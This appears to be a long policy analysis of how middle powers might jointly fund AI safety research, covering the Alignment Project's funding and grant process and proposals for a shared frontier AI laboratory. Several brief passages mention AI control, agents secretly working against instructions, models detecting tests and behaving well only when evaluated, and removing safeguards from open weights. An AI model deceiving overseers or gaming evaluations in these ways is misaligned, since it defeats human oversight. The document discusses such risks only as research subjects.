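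*Weakest-link* precautions protect everyone only as well as the least careful participant allows. The clearest case is keeping dangerous capabilities away from criminals. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that when a developer lets anyone download a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, users can remove the safeguards and train the model further for harmful purposes, and the developer cannot take the release back. If nine developers are careful but a tenth publishes an equally capable model without adequate protection, the precautions of the nine do little to keep those capabilities from criminals.

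More research money alone does not fix a weak link, because somebody still has to persuade, help or compel the least careful developer to take precautions. Research can sometimes make that developer's task much easier, as it would if one team made the best-shot discovery of safeguards that survive later tampering. A fund meant to overcome free riding is therefore most clearly useful for testing and replication. It also has a good but different reason to pay for expensive attempts at a breakthrough.

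### Whether companies will pay anyway

Companies have a commercial reason to invest in safety because customers dislike products that misbehave. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how strong this incentive is, using a mathematical model in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

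The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with the developer over a fee, chooses how much further training to pay for, and competes for customers. Accidents cost the agencies money. Safety data from either side makes accidents rarer, but each extra batch helps less than the last.

Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. But the developer may spend too little to maximise either the industry's profit or a broader measure of economic welfare. Its safety work makes all the agencies more profitable, but the developer recovers only the share of that gain it can negotiate into its fees. Minimum safety standards raise investment in the model, though strict ones cut profits and may drive the developer out of the market.

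The claim that reliability sells is partly right, and it is most convincing for mistakes that paying customers notice. Tsoy's model deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less commercial reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image made with an AI tool can be harmed without ever having been the developer's customer. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in preparations for emergencies. Companies bear the burden of slowing development, restricting a product or paying for standby capacity, while almost everyone benefits.

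*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory research because it needs money up front and its results also benefit competitors. The paper considers public grants essential, but it also describes a way to make the industry pay. Governments could require developers to buy insurance from an insurer they jointly own, which would in effect make them all fund a joint programme of safety research. This would also address Blomquist and colleagues' concern that the language of public goods may obscure the responsibility of the companies and countries that create the risks. However, a middle power would find it hard to impose such a rule on American developers, whereas it could fund grants without US approval.

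### Whether public money would replace company money

Grants could also fail by paying for work that companies would otherwise have funded. The worked example holds outsiders' spending fixed at 60, but they may change it in response to the grants. If a developer cares only that total spending on a problem reaches a certain level, each million from governments lets it cut its own spending by a million, and no extra research takes place.

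Blomquist and colleagues describe a slower version of this effect. If everyone comes to regard safety findings as public property, companies may have to share advances they paid for, and may then invest less in making them. Ho and colleagues worry that a joint project would also draw safety specialists away from the companies, where they can watch new systems being developed and influence how those systems are built. They suggest dual appointments so that researchers can work in both places.

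Public money is probably most likely to replace company spending in subjects that companies already study heavily, such as testing. A fund that paid for more pre-release testing of chatbots might mostly save the companies money. It would add more by paying for research on how people misuse released models, or for checks of the companies' claims. A developer cannot do these checks itself, because their value depends on their independence. Governments could also require companies to match a grant or maintain their own spending, though it may be hard to establish what a company would have spent otherwise.

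### When safety research makes AI more capable

Some discoveries make a model both safer and more powerful. Training on human feedback, one of the methods Tsoy counts as safety investment, also turned awkward text predictors into products people wanted to use. Blomquist and colleagues call this problem the "safety-capability paradox". Understanding a model's inner workings better might help supervisors catch dangerous behaviour, but might also help engineers build a more capable successor.

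The objection that safety research can speed up the development of dangerous systems is especially serious for middle powers. They would pay for a finding and publish it, and the leading American and Chinese developers would be the first to use it. If it led to more dangerous systems sooner, the fund could leave its members less safe than before. States might respond by keeping useful findings secret, which would defeat much of the purpose of paying for them jointly.

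Blomquist and colleagues try to sort safety research by how easily it can be separated from capability work. They consider incident-response plans, testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content fairly easy to separate. Technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems are much harder to separate. The sorting is rough, since they use interpretability as their example of entanglement but later recommend interpretability tools as something funders could credibly separate from capability work. Interpretability projects can differ in this respect, so reviewers would have to judge each proposal on its details.

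Funding only safety work that is easily separated from capability research would be a mistake, because it would exclude alignment, which may matter most. A better test is whether a grant would improve safety much more than it would speed up AI development, compared with no grant. Companies probably have good reason to pay for reliability improvements that are valuable enough to accelerate the industry, so public money should go elsewhere. New safety grants would encourage *safety-washing*, the practice of presenting capability research as safety work, and this test gives some protection against it.

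*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that even competitors gain from working together on certain safety research, partly because a few notorious accidents anywhere could turn people against AI worldwide. On that view, a middle power benefits when a foreign developer adopts its safety method, even without paying for it.

### The political turn away from safety

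In 2025 many governments were giving less attention to the risks of AI. The theory doesn't account for this, since it assumes that governments weigh the benefits of research sensibly and hold back only because others might pay.

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the retreat through the G7, whose members are the United States, Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom and the three largest EU economies. In 2023 the G7 drew up a code of conduct for AI developers that covered investment in safety research and tests for whether models could copy themselves. Its 2025 Statement on AI for Prosperity covered economic growth, energy supply and AI adoption by small businesses, and did not contain the word "safety". In the same year, the Paris AI summit focused on economic opportunity, unlike the two summits before it, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI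 liability law.

Kraus assigns much of the responsibility to the Trump administration, which attacked foreign technology rules and threatened tariffs against countries whose measures harmed American companies. Allies that had other disputes to settle with Washington were reluctant to start one over AI. But France had changed course earlier, in late 2023, when it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models. Only 18 months before, it had proposed that the EU regulate them. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, was warning that heavy compliance costs could kill the company.

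National industry policy competes with safety research for attention, and probably for money. A data centre or a national AI company promises jobs and a visible project that ministers can take credit for. The benefits of a safety grant are harder to see and go partly to other countries. Governments that already feel far behind the United States and China also fear that caution will put them further back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this fear grows when a country believes that others are not taking similar precautions. Funding safety research at a university avoids part of this problem because it doesn't slow any company down, but it still draws on the same budgets and scarce experts as industry policy.

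Some of this reversed in 2026, though more in governments' statements than in their funding. The September call for control of frontier AI and the Paris declaration in November put safety back at the centre of international statements. But Canada and France were the only G7 members among the Paris declaration's first signatories, and neither text includes a research budget.

The June cut-off of foreign access to Anthropic's models gave other countries a reason to worry about powerful AI and an equally good reason to build their own. A finance ministry persuaded by the second reason would spend the money on chips rather than safety research.

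## The Alignment Project, a fund backed by several governments

The governments of the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia all back the Alignment Project, though each has reasons to leave safety research to other governments. UK AISI launched the project on 30 July 2025. It funds research on alignment and on *control*, which means preventing an AI system from causing harm even when it tries to. It is the closest existing fund to what advocates of joint funding want middle powers to build.

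### Who pays

The fund opened with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Government of Canada (2025) gave the sum as £15.9 million. By February 2026, another £12 million had brought the total to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The UK AI Security Institute lists 16 backers, but the official announcements give the amounts of only three contributions.

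| Type of backer | Backer | Amount in the official announcements |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency | None given |
| Canadian bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the research charity CIFAR | C$1 million (about £550,000) |
| Australian public body | Australia's AI Safety Institute | None given |
| Companies | OpenAI | £5.6 million |
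| | Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| | Anthropic, Microsoft | None given |
| Charities and donor funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy | None given |
| Venture investors | Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | None given |

OpenAI's grant is about a fifth of the total, and Canada's contribution is about 2%. OpenAI accounts for nearly half of the £12 million added by February. The remaining £6.4 million came from some combination of Microsoft, Australia, the other new partners and perhaps the original backers, so Australia gave at most £6.4 million and probably far less. Some backers give computing power instead of cash. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic and Amazon would supply computing resources.

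These gaps make it impossible to calculate the governments' exact share, but it is at most £21.4 million, or 79% of the total, after subtracting OpenAI's money. That limit falls to about 61% if the total includes £5 million of Amazon's credits. Official accounts differ on whether it does. The Canadian government named Amazon among the investors behind the £15.9 million, whereas *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) listed the credits as an addition to the fund. The true share is presumably lower than either limit, since other companies and charities also contributed.

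### One call for proposals, several budgets

The backers have not fully merged their money. Davidson said Canada's contribution was specifically for Canadian research. It went to four Canadian teams, which each receive C$165,000 for one year and may get a second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs C$660,000 of the C$1 million, and the remaining C$340,000 would pay for a second year for only two teams.

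Other backers also keep some control over their own share, as each funder may score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant conditions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. Projects usually last between six months and two years, but in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) the institute recommended only four to six months for those it pays for directly. Universities and non-profits typically receive grants, while companies may instead receive venture capital from private backers in exchange for a stake in the business.

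Canada's part therefore works like a *virtual pot*, in which funders consider proposals together but each country pays only for its own successful applicants. British money seems to be less restricted. The fund accepts applicants from anywhere, and the three projects UK AISI showcased are all led from the United States or Canada. UK AISI has not announced which funder is paying for which project, so the money for these three may come from British taxpayers, or from OpenAI and the charities.

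This loose structure makes it easier for a new fund to attract backers. Canada could join without persuading its finance ministry to pay for research abroad, and a venture investor could take part without changing how it invests. But every special condition reduces the chance that the money goes to the best proposal. If all the backers had done as Canada did, the Alignment Project would have been a set of separate national programmes that shared only an application process.

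### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies could apply, subject to checks for fraud and financial instability. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, so most doctoral students could join a team but not lead one. UK AISI offered to help independent researchers find an organisation that could receive the grant for them.

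Applicants had six weeks to submit a short form. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem, 500 for the planned outputs and timetable, and 200 for the budget. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The published timetable gave reviewers one week to assess them.

UK AISI's own researchers, acting as "research sponsors", judged each application on five points:

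- whether it addressed the fund's research priorities
- whether the plan was feasible
- whether the idea was original
- whether others could act on the results
- whether the team could deliver what it promised

A proposal had to pass all five. The institute shortlisted 101 and gave each a research sponsor, who spent three or four weeks helping the applicants improve their plan and budget. To avoid favouritism, sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the final proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 projects.

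| Stage | Applications | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Short form | over 800 | – |
| Full proposal | 101 | under 13% |
| Grant | 60 | 59% |

Most applicants, around 700, were rejected on the basis of the short form of about 1,200 words, and UK AISI gave them no individual feedback. Early rejection spared them weeks of work on a full proposal that would probably have failed. The form also favoured people who already knew how to describe their work in the field's terms, although the fund hoped to attract researchers who had never considered alignment before.

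The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Applicants from at least 34 other countries therefore received nothing. Alignment expertise is concentrated in a few places, so a fair process might have had a similar result. Ruling out a bias towards familiar institutions would require the number of applications from each country and the reviewers' scores.

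UK AISI planned to tell applicants the outcome between 5 and 19 November 2025, less than four months after the launch. It announced the winners publicly in February 2026, less than seven months after the launch, though successful teams may have heard earlier.

### What a grant includes

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. An equal split of £27 million among 60 projects would give each £450,000, about five times what a Canadian team receives for its first year. The fund covers all eligible costs, including salaries, travel, software and some overheads. It does not pay for training or for equipment that a team will mostly use after the project ends.

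Teams can also request cloud computing and credits for commercial models. If Amazon's £5 million were spread evenly over the 60 projects, each would get about £83,000 of computing. That would help a university group that has none, but would not come close to paying to train a frontier model. Research sponsors also advise teams, typically in monthly calls.

The payment rules suit large institutions better than small ones. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team reports on its milestones, so the host has to cover salaries until then. A university can do this easily, but a new non-profit may have to ask for the single advance payment that the fund allows in exceptional cases. Several applicants also worried about hiring. Under the guidance, teams were expected to start work about two weeks after signing the funding agreement, and few universities can recruit a researcher that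 quickly. UK AISI answered that applicants could include recruitment in their timetable.

Teams own what they invent, but they must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use it. No general rule requires them to publish. UK AISI planned to decide on any restrictions case by case, depending on the source of the money, and expected that venture-funded projects might involve commercially sensitive information. The economic case for joint funding depends on others being able to use the findings, so a larger fund would need a firmer rule on publication, with exceptions for results that could help someone cause harm.

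### What the researchers are doing

The most ambitious of the showcased projects is from LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. It is developing Scientist AI, a system that has no goals of its own and is meant to be safe by design. One part of the work tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is, so that the model can separate fact from opinion and is less likely to copy bad behaviour from human writing. Another part uses one component to propose hypotheses and a second to check them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it will deceive people or pursue a hidden agenda.

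Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues approach the problem through economics. They use *mechanism design*, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good outcome, and *information design*, the study of who should know what. They are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and studying what the system should remember. An assistant that forgets earlier conversations cannot use them to work out when someone is testing it, but it may also be less useful. Existing economic theory gives little guidance on this trade-off because employers cannot make human workers forget things on command.

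At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli study *optimisers*, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but researchers cannot predict which of many possible solutions an optimiser will reach. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, designed an alternative whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it on larger models and try to steer training away from solutions that are simple but misaligned. It will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, so this safety research could also make AI more capable.

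In one of the Canadian projects, Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is studying failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model fails dangerously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the problem. Jiang plans to adapt statistical methods made for rare events, which could let evaluators compare two models that both pass every normal test. Stanford's department of management science and engineering describes two more projects at the university. One is about the mathematics of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, and the other is about the data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

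Most of these projects look for a new theory or method. The fund's rules discourage routine testing and replication, the research that free riding harms most. UK AISI asked for original work that went beyond "incremental improvements", so a team that only wanted to repeat someone else's experiment would have struggled to meet that criterion.

It is too early to judge the fund by its findings. Projects last one year by default, so one that began when UK AISI announced the awards would finish in February 2027. At the end of its project, each team must submit a final report, which the institute will compare with what the team agreed to do.

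### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI gave its £5.6 million ($7.5 million) as a grant, which Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said that its own researchers concentrate on work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing, and that outsiders can test ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It said the money would not influence the selection process and would only increase the number of "already-vetted" projects the fund could support.

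The timing makes this promise believable for the first round. Full proposals were due in October 2025, and expert reviewers had already assessed a large pool of them when OpenAI announced its grant the following February, so the company could hardly have changed what people applied for. But the promise covers only that round. The fund's rules allow any funder to apply its own scoring, which OpenAI chose not to do but another company might.

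A donor can also influence a fund without asking for anything, because officials who hope for a second grant may hesitate to fund research that would embarrass the donor. There is no sign that this happened at the Alignment Project, where the conflict of interest is milder because a mathematical theory of misalignment threatens no particular company. The risk would be much greater in a fund that paid people to check whether OpenAI's safety claims were true. Such a fund would do well to refuse donations from the companies it examined, or to collect the money through a compulsory levy that they could not withdraw.

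The advisory board has links to companies and grantees too. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine has a post at Google DeepMind, and Bengio founded LawZero, which received a grant. The advisers guide the fund's general direction, while a separate selection board makes the funding decisions. UK AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. In such a small field, a board with no connections to any applicant would probably lack expertise, but a public record of who took part in each decision would still be a sensible precaution.

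The leading developers also have their own pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total. The fund's calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grant went to Apollo Research for tools that detect, without looking inside the model, when an AI agent is secretly working against its instructions. Another supports the California Institute of Technology's work on detecting biological threats that imitate known proteins.

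Grants from the AI Safety Fund average about $450,000, not much less than the Alignment Project's $600,000, but the two funds differ more in the research they support. The AI Safety Fund, the companies' fund, asked for work on specific dangers and tests, much of which a developer could use directly. The government-led Alignment Project supported economists and physicists whose ideas may never reach a product. This is some evidence that public leadership changes what researchers study even when companies provide part of the money, though two funds are too few to prove it.

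OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory under a government plan of 24 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*. That is more than seven times the Alignment Project's whole budget. The resources may be mostly access to models and computing, which would cost the companies less than cash and could make the laboratory dependent on their products. All four companies behind the Alignment Project are American, and Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) had already linked the earlier pledges to questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

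### The governments that have not joined

No EU, Japanese or South Korean public body backs the fund, although all three would be natural members of a middle-power coalition. At the launch, the British government invited other governments to join and contribute grants, computing or venture funding. Six new backers had joined by February 2026, but Australia's AI Safety Institute was the only government body among them. The institute's summary of its international work, in *About us*, covers joint testing and the network of institutes but not the Alignment Project.

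The rules gave other governments little reason to pay, because a researcher in Munich or Seoul could apply on the same terms as one in London and read any published results. Canada's arrangement did guarantee that its money would reach Canadian teams, who also gained computing and contact with UK AISI. But Canada could have funded the same four teams on its own.

Britain probably took the lead because it expected national benefits. A simple model of free riding leaves these out and would make the EU the likely leader. Ministers presented the fund as a way to cement the country's position as a world leader in AI. UK AISI also received more than 800 research ideas and now has regular contact with 60 teams. The Canadian government similarly described its contribution as a way to position the country and its partners for success. A government may start a fund to gain reputation and contacts,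 but these are a weaker reason to join one that another country already leads.

European governments do contribute to other joint funds. Germany and the Netherlands both pay into the Common Good Cyber Fund, which supports non-profits that defend the public against cyberattacks. It has more member governments than the Alignment Project, but its expected awards for 2026 could be as little as a tenth of the size. Small contributions to an uncontroversial cause are evidently easier to agree on. Neither fund has combined broad membership with a large budget.

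### The second round that did not open

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it promised to open applications for another round in the summer. By 13 August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute still expected to run other academic grant programmes. The institute gave no reason for the change.

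Money may be part of the explanation. UK AISI reported that the first round had awarded over £27 million, which was all the backers were known to have promised. The original £15 million and the £12 million added later had apparently gone to the same group of projects, so a second round needed new contributions. Perhaps too few backers offered them, or perhaps the institute preferred to spend its budget and staff time on something else.

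The backers do not appear to have committed to more than one round. This is a serious weakness in a field where it takes years to train a researcher or develop a theory. A physicist who moved into alignment for a one-year project now has to find another funder or go back to physics. The 41 shortlisted teams that did not win were told they could revise their proposals and try again, but they have no similar round to enter.

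Britain may return to funding research alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists earlier schemes that include a Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 and open to researchers abroad, and a programme that supports 20 projects on the risks of AI in systems such as hospitals and energy grids. New schemes like these could replace some of the lost research money without involving other governments.

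The British government had money for other AI security work. Its October plan included £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. Each sum is more than twice the total the Alignment Project received from all its backers, and most of the benefit from both will stay in Britain.

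## Proposals for a jointly owned frontier AI laboratory

A joint laboratory with its own buildings, staff and chips would be much harder to abandon than the Alignment Project, whose second round UK AISI could postpone with a notice on its website. That is part of the laboratory's appeal to people who want safety research to last. It would also be far more expensive. The Centre for Future Generations' "CERN for AI" would cost about a thousand times as much as the Alignment Project.

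### Five designs

Only one of the main designs, the AI Safety Project, would do only safety research. In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed an institution with plenty of computing power and its own engineers that would get access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that build them. They hoped its prestige would attract leading scientists who had never worked on AI safety. They expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead it, so middle powers acting alone would have to adapt the plan. Middle powers would probably also have less to offer the companies in exchange for access.

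*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for a jointly owned laboratory with four research areas: interpretability and reliability, scaling up promising methods into advanced systems, applying AI to social problems, and developing better hardware. Some of the work would follow the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme directors have wide freedom to choose and fund outside teams. In-house teams would do the work that needs secrecy or close collaboration. Member countries would keep ultimate control, and two boards of independent experts would publicly assess whether the laboratory kept to its mission and how it scaled up and released its models.

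The Oxford blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues, gives more weight to commercial and strategic aims. It proposes a partnership that would produce competitive frontier models and license them to its members. The partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than its member countries, and managers who could act without waiting for every government to agree. Research would range from many small exploratory projects to a few very large training runs. The blueprint presents responsible development as both a goal and a way to attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of the big companies, but it also promises members cheap AI for their industries and stronger armed forces.

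Safety research hardly features in the most expensive plan. In response to the American government's June cut-off of foreign access to Anthropic's models, Leicht (2026) worked out in *The Moonshot* what full independence would take. Governments would fund and own a laboratory that otherwise worked like a private AI company. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to explain its requirements, including those on safety and national security, and to keep officials out of technical decisions. Leicht expects some readers to see a plan and others proof that the idea is hopeless, and concludes that in the real world "none of this will happen".

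A fifth design would bring in the United States. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, modelled it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and those that pay more get more say and earlier access. The American government would make most of the decisions and host the chips. A pilot project would train one frontier model, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after training. If it went well, the partnership would train larger models and gradually absorb rival Western projects. It would contribute to safety mostly by building models carefully, and much less through separate research.

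The designs also differ in who would join and what they would pay:

| Design | Core members | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | United States, United Kingdom, companies and civil society at first | No estimate |
| American-led partnership | United States, its European and Asian allies, Canada, Australia and large technology companies | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 |
| CERN for AI | EU and European Economic Area countries, with partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years |
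| Oxford blueprint | Left to the founders | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure |
| Leicht's coalition | EU, Canada and Australia | About $500 billion over four years |

Leicht would welcome the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea but doubts that they could be relied on to join, given their ties to Washington. Belfield considered an alliance without the United States a second-best option because Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection. Three of the five natural members of a safety research fund might therefore stay out of a laboratory meant to compete with American companies, whereas a grant programme would require much less of them.

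### The laboratory that Europe has launched

EU countries have meanwhile begun to set up a laboratory. *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes the original plan. France, Germany and the European Commission intended to launch a European Frontier AI Initiative in the first quarter of 2026, as the world's best-funded non-profit in the field. They were open to partners from outside the EU and wanted models that were more capable, more reliable and "more aligned with our values".

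On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). EFAI is very probably the earlier initiative under a new name, because it has the same leading backers and non-profit form, and much the same purpose. If so, the launch came at least eight months late. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its founding countries are all EU members, so it does not yet include the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan or South Korea.

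Telecompaper puts EFAI's initial funding at over €1 billion. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Governments are adding time on public computers, which may account for much of the rest. Leicht expects governments to bear most of the cost of a frontier laboratory, but most of EFAI's money is private.

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives the best available figure for the computing time, 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI computing. It is a weak source, because AI agents wrote it and no human read it before publication. About 11,400 GPUs running continuously would provide that much time. Jupiter, the German public supercomputer, has roughly twice as many, 24,000.

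MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists EFAI's early research priorities as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), AI agents, AI for robots and other physical systems, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Safety is not on the list, and researchers could either study or ignore reliability under any of these headings. EFAI so far looks like a laboratory for inventing new kinds of AI, and its founders would have to choose to make safety a large part of its work.

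### The blueprint's argument for pooling

The Oxford blueprint gives the fullest explanation of why countries should build frontier AI together. It starts by noting that running a model costs more as the number of users grows, while training it costs the same however many people use it. If training costs €6 billion, a country of 60 million people would spend €100 per person alone, but €10 per person if it split the cost equally with nine countries of the same size. Each country would still pay to run the model for its own users.

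The arithmetic is correct, but it favours American companies even more, because they can spread the cost of training over customers worldwide. The blueprint itself predicts that high fixed costs will lead to markets in which a few developers win nearly everything. The cost-sharing argument therefore shows only that a joint laboratory would be cheaper than several national ones. Its supporters have to put a high value on independence to argue that it would be better than buying American models.

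Abecassis and colleagues argue that members already have much of what the laboratory would need. They counted on Europe's public supercomputers and on five "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. That timetable now looks unrealistic, because the EU opened bidding only in July 2026, when it offered €10 billion towards seven gigafactories, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) described it as a €30 billion call with only about €1 billion committed, and noted that the chips would still be American.

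Chips in several countries are also harder to use together than the same number in one place. The blueprint expects data centres to share some training work across borders but accepts that concentrated computing will keep an advantage. Belfield mentions an experiment in which training a small model was 1.7 to 2.3 times slower when the work was spread out. Leicht would take public computers away from the scientists who use them now, which would harm research in a way that wouldn't appear in the laboratory's budget.

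The blueprint points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. This overstates how many the laboratory could recruit. The count, which is based on Google Scholar profiles labelled "machine learning", would include a Canadian who has spent 20 years in California. It also covers every other country, including many that would never join. Citations are a good sign of scientific influence, but a frontier laboratory also needs engineers who have run very large training jobs, most of whom work for the leading companies.

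The case for sharing data is more modest and more convincing. Most training text is already public, and the expensive part is paying experts to check, label and write examples. Ten countries that need a model to handle medical questions well could jointly pay doctors to write one large set of examples. A safety research fund could pay for a shared set of test questions in the same way, without owning a frontier model.

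The last step in the blueprint's argument is that countries with strong data protection and courts are well placed to sell more reliable AI to hospitals, manufacturers and governments, which hesitate to use AI they cannot rely on. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a finding by the consultancy Deloitte that organisations that trust AI are 26% more likely to adopt it. This doesn't show that trust leads to adoption, since an organisation may trust AI because it has already used it successfully.

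If the unmet demand for reliable AI is as large as the blueprint suggests, existing companies also have a strong reason to meet it. They already have better models to start from, and customers would pay them for the improvement. Public money would be easier to justify for problems that buyers do not notice or will not pay to solve, such as a model that behaves well only during testing. The blueprint's commercial argument is therefore weak support for a safety research fund.

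### What it would cost to reach the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues projected two costs from past growth. One is the cost of the most expensive training run of the year, which they expect to grow 2.4-fold annually. The other is the price of the leading *cluster*, a large set of linked chips that works as one computer, which they expect to grow 1.9-fold:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
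| Leading training run | $0.48 billion | $1.15 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The starting points are two models from Elon Musk's company xAI. The $480 million is the estimated cost of training Grok 4, including electricity and a share of the price of the chips, which wear out or become obsolete after a few years. The $3 billion is the purchase price of the hardware for Grok 3. Adding the two rows would count some of the chips twice. Neither figure includes salaries.

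Small changes in the assumed growth rate greatly alter the projected cost. CFG's commentary says the cost of developing frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the run that cost $480 million in 2025 would cost $20.6 billion in 2028, three times the blueprint's figure. The blueprint also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who expected individual runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. It repeats Epoch AI's warning that the method behind the figures is unreliable.

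Even perfect forecasts of these two prices would not be enough to estimate the laboratory's budget. The blueprint's notes acknowledge that a leading developer may carry out several such projects in a year. It also pays for experiments that fail, and for enough computing for its researchers to try ideas before a big run. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, or $15 billion a year, which is more than two and a half times what the blueprint expected a leading cluster to cost outright in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the rent presumably covers power, maintenance and a profit for xAI, and Anthropic may use part of the cluster to serve customers. However, the rent is only part of what Anthropic spends on computing.

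Buying a leading cluster every year from 2026 to 2028 would cost a laboratory about $37 billion at the blueprint's prices. The CERN for AI's three-year budget is worth $34–40 billion at the exchange rate of July 2026. That might cover the clusters, but would leave little or nothing for staff, electricity and the plan's other research. CFG first estimated the budget in 2024, when reaching the frontier cost much less.

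Leicht tried to price the whole organisation:

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving AI companies | $65 billion |
| Computing to use until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
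| Buying useful parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Power supply and electricity grids | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

The largest item is based on about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. The five gigafactories in the blueprint would have had about a sixth as many chips. Leicht says the figures could be far off but is fairly confident of their order of magnitude. The second-largest item is the least certain, because nobody knows how much it would cost to keep the support of voters in a dozen or more countries. Without that item, the total would still exceed $400 billion.

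Brookings estimates that a credible effort in industrial AI and robotics would need a similar amount, several hundred billion dollars. American spending makes these estimates believable. Leicht's average of $125 billion a year is only about 15% of the $828 billion that five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026, although those companies also serve hundreds of millions of customers, which a new laboratory would not have to do.

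The blueprint argues that a laboratory with good ideas need not match this spending. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier for much less money. Leicht objects that the low figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run, and that a rich company with many researchers would probably find a better method first. EFAI is betting on new methods with a fraction of even the CERN for AI's budget. Its €800 million of private money over five years would cover about three weeks of Anthropic's rent for Colossus. That may be enough to make a discovery, but not to turn it into a frontier model.

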